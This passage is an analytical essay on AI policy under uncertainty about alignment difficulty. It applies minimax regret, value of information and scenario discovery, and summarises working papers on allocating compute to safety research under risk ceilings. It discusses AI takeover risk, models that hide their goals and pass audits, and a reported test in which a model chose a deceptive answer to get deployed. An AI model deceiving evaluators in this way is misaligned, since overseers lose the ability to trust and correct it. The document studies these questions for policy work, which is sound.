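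A planner who doesn't trust any probabilities could instead pick the measure with the best worst case, a rule called maximin. The first two measures then tie at zero, and slowing development ranks below them because it might add half a point of risk. The rule ignores the 5 points that slowing might remove. Small harms can also change the ranking. If improving present methods hid enough problems to add even 0.1 points of risk in the hard regime, research on hard cases would rank first alone.

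Minimax regret compares each measure with the best one for the regime that turns out to be real. If measure $i$ removes $v_{ij}$ points in regime $j$, its regret there is

$$\max_k v_{kj} - v_{ij}$$

and the planner picks the measure whose largest regret is smallest. Slowing development wins easily. The most it can lose is 2 points, in the middle regime, whereas a planner who only improved present methods would lose 5 points if alignment were hard.

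The rule has two well-known weaknesses. First, it ignores probabilities. It would still select slowing development if the hard regime had a one-in-a-thousand chance, although slowing would then remove about 0.26 points on average and better present methods would remove 1.3. Second, adding an option can change the rule's choice even if the rule rejects that option. Suppose a programme against misuse would remove 4.5 points in the easy regime and nothing elsewhere. Its largest regret is 5, so the rule rejects it. But adding it raises slowing development's regret in the easy regime to 5, so the rule now selects research on hard cases, whose largest regret is 4.5.

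If the planner can split the budget and each measure's effect shrinks in proportion to its share, a mixture can have a smaller maximum regret than any single measure. Giving about 70% to slowing and 30% to research on hard cases cuts the maximum regret from 2 points to 1.4. The average at 50/30/20 hardly changes, at about 1.34.

The table assumes that the planner can bring about a slowdown in development directly. If the planner can only campaign for one, the campaign's value depends on the regimes in which governments are likely to agree. Suppose a campaign has a 24% chance of success on average and no effect if it fails. If the chance is the same in every regime, the campaign reduces risk by 0.32 points on average. If instead the danger is visible when alignment is hard, the chance might be 60% in the hard regime and 15% in the others. The average chance is still 24%, but the campaign now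 reduces risk by 0.65 points because it is more likely to succeed in the hard regime, where slowing development reduces risk most.

### Effort in proportion to probability

When a field doesn't know how hard its problem is, one heuristic is to divide researchers among the possible levels of difficulty according to how likely each one is. If there is a 75% chance that alignment is very hard, three-quarters of the researchers would work on methods for that case.

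This is exactly right under one set of assumptions. Suppose that work aimed at regime $i$ helps only in that regime and has logarithmic returns, $k_i \ln x_i$. The field as a whole should then make the expected marginal effects equal:

$$\frac{p_i k_i}{x_i} = \text{constant} \qquad\text{so}\qquad x_i \propto p_i k_i$$

If doubling effort achieves the same in every regime, the $k_i$ are equal and effort should be split in proportion to probability. Otherwise, it should be split in proportion to probability times $k_i$. For example, if the easy, middle and hard cases have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and their $k_i$ are in the ratio 1 to 4 to 0.5, they should get about 28%, 67% and 6% of the effort. The hard case's share falls from 20% to 6% because work on it achieves so little, although a measure other than research, such as slowing development, might achieve a great deal there.

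The best budget split also depends on the shape of the returns. Under the power law that Open Philanthropy used for GiveWell, and with equal $k_i$, someone who assigns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to three regimes should split the budget about 74/19/6 among them. If returns were linear, the whole budget should go to one regime.

The heuristic is also easy to misapply, because it describes the whole field's allocation, not a single funder's. Suppose the field already devotes 80 units to easy cases, 15 to middle ones and 5 to hard ones, with equal $k_i$ and the same 50/30/20 belief. A new funder with 10 units who copied the proportions would add 5 units to the easy cases, which are already the most crowded. The funder would do best to give 3 units to the middle cases and 7 to the hard ones. Chris Olah of Anthropic, whose description of the range from easy to impossible prompted Martin's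 scale, suggested something similar when he said he would support any method just beyond the present margin of safety research that others wouldn't already be working on.

Neither version accounts for methods that do harm in the wrong regime. Martin asks in a footnote whether anyone could model the best allocation with those harms included. The table in this section could include them as negative entries, but someone would have to estimate how much a method that only appears to work increases risk.

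### What it is worth to know the regime

Some researchers argue that finding out how hard alignment is should come before trying to solve it. They think finding out may be easier than solving it, and that governments won't stop AI development without convincing evidence that they must. Anthropic takes a milder position and calls this work one of its top priorities.

The table gives a way to price the information. A planner who learned the regime before choosing would remove 1 point in the easy regime, 4 in the middle one and 5 in the hard one:

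$$(0.5\times1 + 0.3\times4 + 0.2\times5) - 1.35 = 2.70 - 1.35 = 1.35$$

Perfect knowledge of the regime would therefore double the expected reduction in risk. With probabilities of 60/30/10, it would add 1.05 points. Learning only whether the regime is hard would still add 0.85 points at the first set of probabilities, because the planner would slow down if the regime were hard and fund research on hard cases if it weren't.

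No real test is perfect. Suppose a study raises an alarm 70% of the time if alignment is hard and 10% of the time if it isn't. The study would be worth about 0.5 points, which is a large return for a study, but this depends on the planner being free to act on an alarm.

Delay also reduces the value of learning which regime applies. If waiting for the answer halved the effect of every measure, the benefit with perfect knowledge would fall from 2.70 to 1.35. The planner could get the same benefit by slowing development at once, so the knowledge would be worth nothing. Research on the question therefore needn't come first. A planner can begin with a measure that keeps the other options open while the study runs, and slowing development may be one.

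Ranking is harder if the worst regime looks like the best one. Anthropic warns that pessimistic scenarios might look optimistic until someone builds very powerful systems. Suppose a test can detect the middle regime, where models misbehave in ways that researchers can see, but gives the same clean result in the easy and hard regimes. A clean result rules out only the middle regime, so it raises the chance of the hard regime from 20% to 29%. The planner should then slow development, because that removes 1.07 points on average, compared with 0.71 for improving present methods.

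This reverses if the planner started at 60/30/10, because a clean result then leaves the probability of the hard regime at only 14%. A developer who cites clean tests as a reason to move faster should therefore say what the tests would have found if the model were good at hiding.

Solving the easy parts of alignment first and watching how the work goes has the same weakness. Researchers might make steady progress on making models polite and truthful, yet learn little about whether their methods will still work after a sudden change in what models can do. They would learn more by looking for the predicted failures directly, for instance by trying to produce a small model that hides its goals during training.

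### Searching for the conditions that break a plan

Robust decision making starts from a plan instead of a forecast. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, developed it for problems where experts can't agree on probabilities, such as climate and water policy. Analysts run a candidate plan through a model under thousands of combinations of assumptions. They look for the conditions in which it fails, change the plan to cope with them, and run it again. They wait until the end to ask decision makers whether the remaining failures are likely enough to worry about.

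In scenario discovery, a computer searches for a simple range of inputs that contains many failures and few successes. Its coverage is the share of all failures that lie inside the range, and its density is the share of cases inside the range that are failures.

As an invented example, let $d$ be the difficulty of alignment and $u$ the share of rivals who refuse to slow down, both between 0 and 1. Suppose that slowing development removes

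$$5d - 4u$$

points of risk. An analyst who tries values evenly spread over both ranges finds that slowing increases the risk in 40% of cases. The range with $d$ below 0.5 and $u$ above 0.4 has a coverage of 70% and a density of 93%. In words, slowing mostly backfires when alignment is on the easy side and more than two-fifths of rivals carry on.

The planner can't control $d$, but can make the slowdown conditional on $u$. Under a revised plan, developers slow down only if at least 60% of their rivals join. This plan increases risk in 6.4% of cases instead of 40%, and the average reduction over all cases rises from 0.5 to 0.68 points. These percentages are shares of the cases the analyst tried, not probabilities, so the planner still has to judge whether the remaining failures are realistic.

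AI policy has so far borrowed more from scenario planning, which is less mathematical. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends it because forecasting has done so little to settle disagreements. In one tournament, experts and skilled forecasters debated the risk of extinction from AI for months without converging. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) consulted experts and combined possible values of key parameters to build five scenarios for decisions under deep uncertainty, including one in which capabilities plateau. Scenario discovery instead starts with a plan and derives scenarios from the conditions under which it fails. Scenarios written in advance may not include any in which a particular plan fails.

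AI 2040 uses a test called scenario scrutiny. Hamamoto explains that the test is to write a detailed, plausible story in which the proposed policy succeeds, and that many proposals fail it. Writing the story can expose a missing step, but it follows only one path, while a simulation could try thousands.

A planner can also count how many conditions a plan depends on. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions in Google's safety plan of April 2025 and argues that the plan fails if any one of them is not met. If each condition independently had a 90% chance of being met, all eight would be met only 43% of the time. The essay argues for plans that work if any one of several conditions holds. If three independent routes each had a 50% chance of working, there would be an 88% chance that at least one works, though routes that all rely on the same AI being trustworthy could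 fail together.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

It is easier to show from the public evidence that complacency is unwarranted than to tell whether we are in the middle regime or the hard one. In the 2026 attack by AI agents that Graber modelled, present methods, as developers applied them, did not prevent serious misbehaviour. But Martin's level 2 requires diligent training, so the cause could have been careless use of methods that are good enough. The attack also did not show that the agents had lasting goals of their own, as they would at the harder levels.

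Evidence like this can still change a ranking. Suppose such an incident had a 20% chance of happening in the easy regime and a 50% chance in each of the others. A planner who began at 60/30/10 should move to about 37/47/16. Slowing development, which had been last by a wide margin, rises to second with an average of 1.5 points, behind research on hard cases, which averages nearly 2. The likelihoods are guesses, but the order changes even though the incident doesn't help distinguish the middle regime from the hard one.

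Staged tests are even harder to interpret. In 2024 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, told OpenAI's o1-preview to pursue a given goal above everything else. In one case the model chose the answer that would get it deployed so that it could pursue the goal afterwards. The test showed that a model could reason its way to deception, but not how often ordinary training would produce such a goal, because the testers had supplied it.

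Attempts to repair misaligned models could provide more evidence about how difficult alignment is. Researchers at Anthropic have proposed auditing a model repeatedly during training with many methods at once. If they found signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, rewind the training and try again. If they kept failing in the same way, they would change plans and try to explain why alignment looks intractable.

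When developers retrain until a model passes an audit, the pass is weaker evidence of alignment than it seems. Suppose the audit catches 80% of misaligned models and never raises a false alarm. If half of all training attempts produce a misaligned model, a model that passes has a 17% chance of being misaligned. If 90% of attempts do, the chance is 64%. Outsiders who see only the pass can't distinguish these cases, but developers would discard an average of about 0.7 attempts in the first and 2.6 in the second, assuming attempts are independent. Publishing the number of discarded attempts would therefore help outsiders judge which regime holds.

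When a developer withholds a model that failed an alignment test, it shows that the test could detect a failure and that the company would accept a loss to avoid it. It doesn't show whether the company can fix the model, or how many failures the test misses. Governments have also acted on particular models. Mowshowitz cites the slowdowns that followed Anthropic's Claude Mythos as proof that fantastical-sounding steps can happen within months. But delaying one model is much easier than slowing every developer, and it doesn't require China's agreement.

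Statements of support have multiplied since AI 2040 appeared. Hamamoto lists an open letter of July 2026 in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to pace AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the same, and Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee, where he recommended far more transparency and limits on the computing power that companies use to automate AI research. Neither these statements nor the White House Accord oblige any developer to slow down. The statements are evidence that Plans A and C+ have more support than before, but only weak evidence that anyone will carry them out.

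*Plan A by AI 2040* is more hopeful and suggests, with low confidence, that alarming events are arriving at roughly the rate needed to frighten governments into a deal like Plan A. In August, the AI Futures Project adjusted its advice, suggesting that the US might start with domestic regulation and seek an international agreement afterwards, which would put Plan C+ before Plan A.

Time may also be shorter than the scenario assumes. In AI 2040, AI research becomes fully automated in 2030 if nobody intervenes, but in September Kokotajlo gave even odds that this would happen by the end of 2028. On his estimate, a programme that needs five years to build political support would be too late, even if support is growing.

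AI 2040's co-authors have all seen this evidence and still disagree about how hard alignment is. Greenblatt puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI under Plan C at about 20%, while Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, the scenario's lead author, put it at roughly 70%.

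## Where extra safety compute should come from, a worked case

Several of the plans in AI 2040 call for more safety research, which needs computing power, or compute, that AI companies already use for other things. A company can free some by serving its customers less or by slowing its research on more capable models. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares these two sources in a November 2026 working paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Either source can require the smaller sacrifice, and the paper's equations are simple enough to show what determines which one does.

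### The proposal that supplies the numbers

The main risk figures come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of ideas for US regulation that the group put together in about a week and published in August 2026. It gives the government four options:

- Pause improvements to the most advanced models for a while, for instance by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers.
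- Set minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish.
- Let companies use only models that are at least nine months old to help with AI research.
- Cap the existential risk that each company may run, for example at 1% a month, with outside assessors judging the risk.

The AI Futures Project would start with the simplest option and work towards the risk cap. It considers the cap the best option in principle because a company could still move quickly when it had a strong case that doing so was safe. But a cap needs assessors who can quantify the risk and resist pressure from the companies. Regulators also can't easily tell safety research from capability research, a problem the second option's publication rule addresses. A company that has to publish its results gains little by passing off capability research as safety work,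 because its competitors benefit too.

The proposal illustrates the cap with an example in which AI, at full speed, takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This takeoff period carries a 75% risk of irreversible AI takeover, which the cap would cut to about 40%. The group also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It says it is highly uncertain about takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment, and gives the figures only "for the sake of example".

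### Three uses of compute

Gan models a single company that, at full speed, uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. These shares are assumptions, though Anthropic has estimated that safety took about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026. The company's total compute doubles every six months, so the amount each use receives grows even if its share stays constant.

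Capability $F$ rises from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end, at the rate

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \phi(F)\sqrt{xK}$$

where $K$ is total compute, $x$ is the share that goes to capability research, and $\phi(F)$ is the productivity of research done with the help of models at level $F$. Productivity rises tenfold over the period because better models speed up the research. The square root means that halving the research share slows progress by 29%. Since compute also keeps growing, a company that halved its research share throughout would finish after 22.1 months instead of 18.

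Progress in the model is slow at first and then very fast. At full speed, the company takes 15 months to get halfway up the capability scale and three more to cover the other half.

### Risk per month and risk per step

The hazard of catastrophe, here an irreversible loss of human control over AI, is

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\frac{dF}{dt}\right]e^{-S}$$

The first term is the risk per month of having a model in use, and the second is the risk per step of training a stronger one. These are the same two hazards as in the earlier example of stretching rapid progress from 18 months to 36.

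Slowing down therefore increases the risk that accrues each month and leaves the risk from each development step unchanged. Suppose a step takes three months, with a hazard of 0.02 per month and 0.06 for the step itself, or 0.12 in total. Taking six months would raise the total to 0.18, so the slower pace would be safer only if safety research used the extra time to cut that total by more than a third.

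Safety research lowers the hazard through $S$, the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to $S$ halves every later hazard, of both kinds. If $s$ is the share of compute that goes to safety research, the stock grows at the rate

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}\right)$$

When safety research gets the usual 5% of compute, a month of it removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Half of that progress needs no dedicated compute, because a company learns by studying the models it has in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so doubling the share speeds up overall progress by only about a fifth.

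The productivity of safety research, $\sigma$, is the least certain number in the model. Gan chose 0.086 per month to fit the 40% figure, applying it to a 12-month pause at the start instead of a risk cap. Gan also assumes that each kind of risk contributes half of the hazard at full speed, and that three-quarters of the hazard comes in the upper half of the capability range, which on this timetable is the last three months.

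### Why the cheaper source changes

The regulator in the model wants to minimise the chance of catastrophe within two limits. A service budget caps the value that customers may lose. In the baseline, the cap is 11.5% of what they would have received during the 18 months at full speed, or about two months of average service. There is also a deadline, which allows each level of capability to arrive at most 12 months late and represents the risk that a rival could overtake during a longer delay.

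The value of services grows with the square root of customers' compute, so a budget of 11.5% of that value allows customers' share of compute to fall from 45% to $0.45\times(1-0.115)^2$, or about 35.2%. Safety research then gets 14.8%, nearly three times its usual share, while capability research stays at 50%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57.7%.

Suppose the regulator now wants to move one more percentage point of compute into safety research. Taking it from customers doesn't delay any new capability, while taking it from capability research delays the end of the takeoff period by 0.11 months. Each month of delay adds some risk, but it also gives safety knowledge more time to build up before capabilities reach the most dangerous levels. With Gan's numbers, the second effect is larger, and a point taken from capability research removes 25% more hazard than one taken from customers.

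Delay also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and more compute. When the takeoff period ends, the company no longer needs capability research and can give that compute to customers. If they can use all of it, their share rises to 95%, and they lose a lot with each month of delay. If the chips are unsuitable for serving customers, their share is only 45%, and they lose much less by waiting.

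| Source of the extra point | Customers' share after takeoff | Hazard removed | Services lost | Hazard removed per 1% of services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Any | 0.033 | 1.26% | 0.026 |
| Capability research | 95% | 0.041 | 2.11% | 0.019 |
| Capability research | 45% | 0.041 | 1.18% | 0.035 |

If $c$ is the customers' share after the takeoff period, the percentage of services lost when capability research gives up a point is about

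$$0.95 + 3.06\left(\sqrt{c} - 0.594\right)$$

The first number is the loss from waiting for better models, and the rest is the loss from waiting for the compute. Capability research is the better source as long as this total is less than 1.25 times the 1.26% lost when customers give up the point, or about 1.57%. That requires $\sqrt{c}$ to be below 0.797, so $c$ must be below 63.5%. Above that threshold, customers are the better source.

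Either side of the threshold is plausible. In the registration statement for its share offering, Anthropic describes its compute as one pool that it can direct to research or customers, and says that demand has historically exceeded capacity. It also warns that some of its infrastructure may suit its needs poorly if they change.

### What moves the threshold

Gan recalculated the threshold after changing one assumption at a time. The last column of the table shows whether taking compute from customers or from capability research is the smaller sacrifice. The cases range from customers getting no larger share after the takeoff period to customers getting all the compute that capability research gives up. If the threshold is above 100%, taking compute from capability research is the smaller sacrifice however much compute customers can use.

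| Assumption | Threshold | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63.5% | Depends on customers' later share |
| Capability research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% | Customers |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% | Capability research |
| Three-quarters of safety progress needs no dedicated compute | 75.2% | Depends on customers' later share |
| Nine-tenths of safety progress needs no dedicated compute | 116.0% | Capability research |
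| Service budget of 34.5% | 106.5% | Capability research |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% | Customers |
| Takeoff takes 36 months | 60.9% | Depends on customers' later share |
| Full-speed risk is 25% | 63.5% | Depends on customers' later share |

Three conditions favour taking the extra safety compute from capability research rather than from customers. The first is a large research programme, which slows down less than a small one when it loses a point of compute, so the delay does customers less harm. The second is that most safety progress needs no dedicated compute. Adding compute then helps little, but slowing capability research still gives that progress more time. The third is a larger service budget. At a budget of 34.5%, customers keep only about 19% of the compute, and taking another point from them does about a third more harm than in the baseline. Capability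 research becomes the better source at a budget of about 30%, even if customers could later use 95% of the compute.

The 63.5% figure is therefore of little use for planning. It hardly depends on the full-speed risk or the length of the takeoff period, and it stays between 61.8% and 65.3% when Gan changes how the hazard divides between months and steps, when the hazard arrives, or how much a pause would achieve. But plausible changes in the research share or the returns to compute can move it past either extreme. The effect of the budget is more robust. Even if safety research is a tenth as productive, raising the budget from 11.5% to 69.1% lifts the threshold from 38% to 140%.

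Gan uses company accounts to argue that extra safety compute should now come from capability research. Capability research becomes the better source once it takes more than 64% of compute, and in the first half of 2026 at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending went to something other than paying customers. However, that 73% includes free users and the company's internal use. If these took more than nine percentage points, the research share would be below 64%. Estimates for OpenAI fall on both sides of the 64% threshold, at about three-quarters of compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025.

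Evidence about demand points in the same direction as Gan's conclusion, and more strongly. If prices reflect the value of the last unit sold, the square-root formula for services implies that a 1% fall in price raises demand by 2%. Gan cites a study of the language-model market that found a response only slightly above 1%, so extra compute loses its value to customers much faster than the baseline assumes. Replacing the square root with a fourth root, which implies a response of about 1.3%, raises the threshold to 240%. These are short-run estimates, and customers may respond more over several years, but on present evidence the baseline probably understates the loss from taking compute from customers.

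### Spending early

The abstract reports a larger fall in risk than the one from 75% to 57.7%. It comes from changing the shares over time.

| Rule, with a service budget of 11.5% | Risk if full speed carries 75% | Risk if full speed carries 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Constant shares, customers pay | 57.7% | 16.3% |
| Changing shares, customers pay | 51.0% | 13.8% |
| Changing shares, capability research may pay too | 50.1% | 13.4% |

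The rules with changing shares can adjust them at 11 points on the capability scale. In the second row, safety research starts with more than a third of all compute and returns to 5% by the halfway mark. That mark comes in month 15, when most of the danger still lies ahead. Taking compute from customers early also does them less harm. By the end of the period, there is eight times as much compute and each unit provides better service, so a given share is worth about 8.5 times as much to them.

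The last row assumes that customers can use no more than 45% of the compute. If they can use all of it, taking compute from capability research too improves the result by only 0.002 points. With a small budget, the timing of safety research thus matters more than where its compute comes from. The source matters more as the budget grows. With a budget of 69.1%, the best rule that Gan found lowers the risk to 30.0% if the compute comes only from customers, and to between 14.5% and 21.1% if it can also come from capability research, depending on how much compute customers can use afterwards. The source also matters more if capability research starts with 65% of the compute. Taking some of that compute can then improve the result by 8.5 points even with the small budget.

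The case for using safety compute early depends on two assumptions. The first is that safety research doesn't become much more productive as AI improves. Its productivity would have to rise more than threefold over the period before it could be better to use relatively more compute later. The AI Futures Project expects late months to be far more valuable, because smarter AI could help with alignment and governance. The second assumption is that learning depends on the share of compute and not the amount, so safety researchers learn no faster with eight times as many chips. If learning sped up with the amount of compute, the case for using it early would be weaker, though the hazard still ahead would still favour doing so.

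The risk levels are less reliable than the comparisons. If a 12-month pause would cut the full-speed risk to 30% or 50% instead of 40%, the 51.0% becomes 43.2% or 58.1%. Gan had Anthropic's Claude derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, and reports checking all of its output. The threshold is easy to recalculate by hand from the published equations. The rules with changing shares came from a numerical search, and Gan doesn't claim that they are the best possible. A mistake in the code could affect those results, but the inputs are a larger source of uncertainty because they are guesses.

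### A rule chosen before the facts are known

A regulator may have to fix the shares before anyone knows how well safety research works. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* tests 11,804 sets of constant shares in 13 versions of the model, each with different assumptions about safety research or about whether danger continues after the takeoff period. It then uses minimax regret to choose among the sets that meet the budget and the deadline in every version.

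If customers can later use all the compute, the chosen rule keeps capability research at 50% and gives safety research 14.5%. In the ten versions where safety research doesn't also advance capability, a regulator who knew the facts could not choose better constant shares. In the other three, a unit of safety compute also advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability compute. Better models then arrive sooner and customers lose less, so an informed regulator could allocate more compute to safety research. The largest regret, 5.9 percentage points, occurs in one of these three versions.

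In this exercise, learning whether safety research also advances capability would remove the largest regret, while learning that safety research is unproductive wouldn't reduce it at all. The second result occurs because the service budget is fixed in advance, so the regulator spends all of it no matter how much the spending improves safety. In Jones's model, the planner also chooses how much to spend, and that amount depends heavily on how effective the spending is.

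A rule with a small regret can also leave a very high risk. If safety research is a quarter as productive and the dangers are the same, the chosen rule leaves a 96.8% chance of catastrophe, yet its regret is zero because no other rule within the compute budget does better.

### Promising a risk ceiling and a deadline

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses nearly the same model to examine whether a regulator can promise both a maximum monthly hazard and a maximum delay. The hazard ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each, which is close to the AI Futures Project's 1%. The deadline again allows 12 months of delay, so development can take up to 30 months.

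With no safety knowledge, the final AI system would carry a risk per month of 2.82, about 57 times the ceiling. The company therefore needs a minimum stock of safety knowledge before it finishes:

$$S \ge \ln\frac{2.82}{0.0492} \approx 4.05$$

This amounts to halving the hazard 5.8 times. Putting all the compute into safety research multiplies the usual rate of learning by only 2.74, to 0.236 a month, so building the stock takes at least 17.2 months. If safety research is $a$ times as productive as Gan's estimate, the company can meet both limits only if

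$$a \ge \frac{4.05}{0.236\times 30} \approx 0.57$$

No allocation of compute avoids this limit. If a regulator can't rule out productivity below 0.57, it can't guarantee that both promises will be kept. If it can't set any minimum for productivity, it can't guarantee any ceiling below 2.82.

Meeting the condition isn't enough, because the company also has to develop its models. In Gan's plan, the company puts all its compute into safety research for the first 12 months. Its compute quadruples during that time, so it can then follow the full-speed path with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50% and use the rest for safety. This plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 times the estimate. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 times the estimate, nobody has shown whether any plan would work.

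At a productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe. Customers would lose 13% of the services they would otherwise receive over five years, including all services in the first 30 months. Better evidence would greatly reduce the loss needed to keep the promise. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the estimate, 7.5 months of initial safety research would be enough. Customers would then lose 4.1% of five-year services, though still about half of those in the first two years.

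The ceiling provides much less protection than the 8% suggests. A hazard that stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months would give a total risk of 77%, slightly more than at full speed. The plan does better because its hazard reaches the ceiling only at the very end. A regulator who cares about total risk should cap it as well as the monthly rate.

The plan also assumes that safety lessons from early models will still apply to much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge became useless as capability rose, the plan would need safety research to be more productive than Gan estimates. Under the baseline assumptions, a 12-month pause for safety research reduces risk most if it starts immediately. But if half the knowledge is lost and safety research also becomes three times as productive by the end, the best time to start is after about nine months. The risk is then 27%, compared with 30% for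 an immediate pause.

Gan also works out what happens if safety research achieves nothing. Minimum compute shares that left 7.7% for capability research would then raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company would spend longer at every dangerous level. A 12-month pause at the start would still lower the risk by 4.7 points. Compute would keep accumulating during the pause, while the models are fairly safe, so the company would later pass through the dangerous levels faster. A pause that began after month 13 would raise the risk. The benefit of the early pause depends on the risk per step staying the same at higher speeds. The AI Futures Project worries about this kind of acceleration, and thinks AI could advance extremely quickly if a deal between countries left many chips idle and then broke down.
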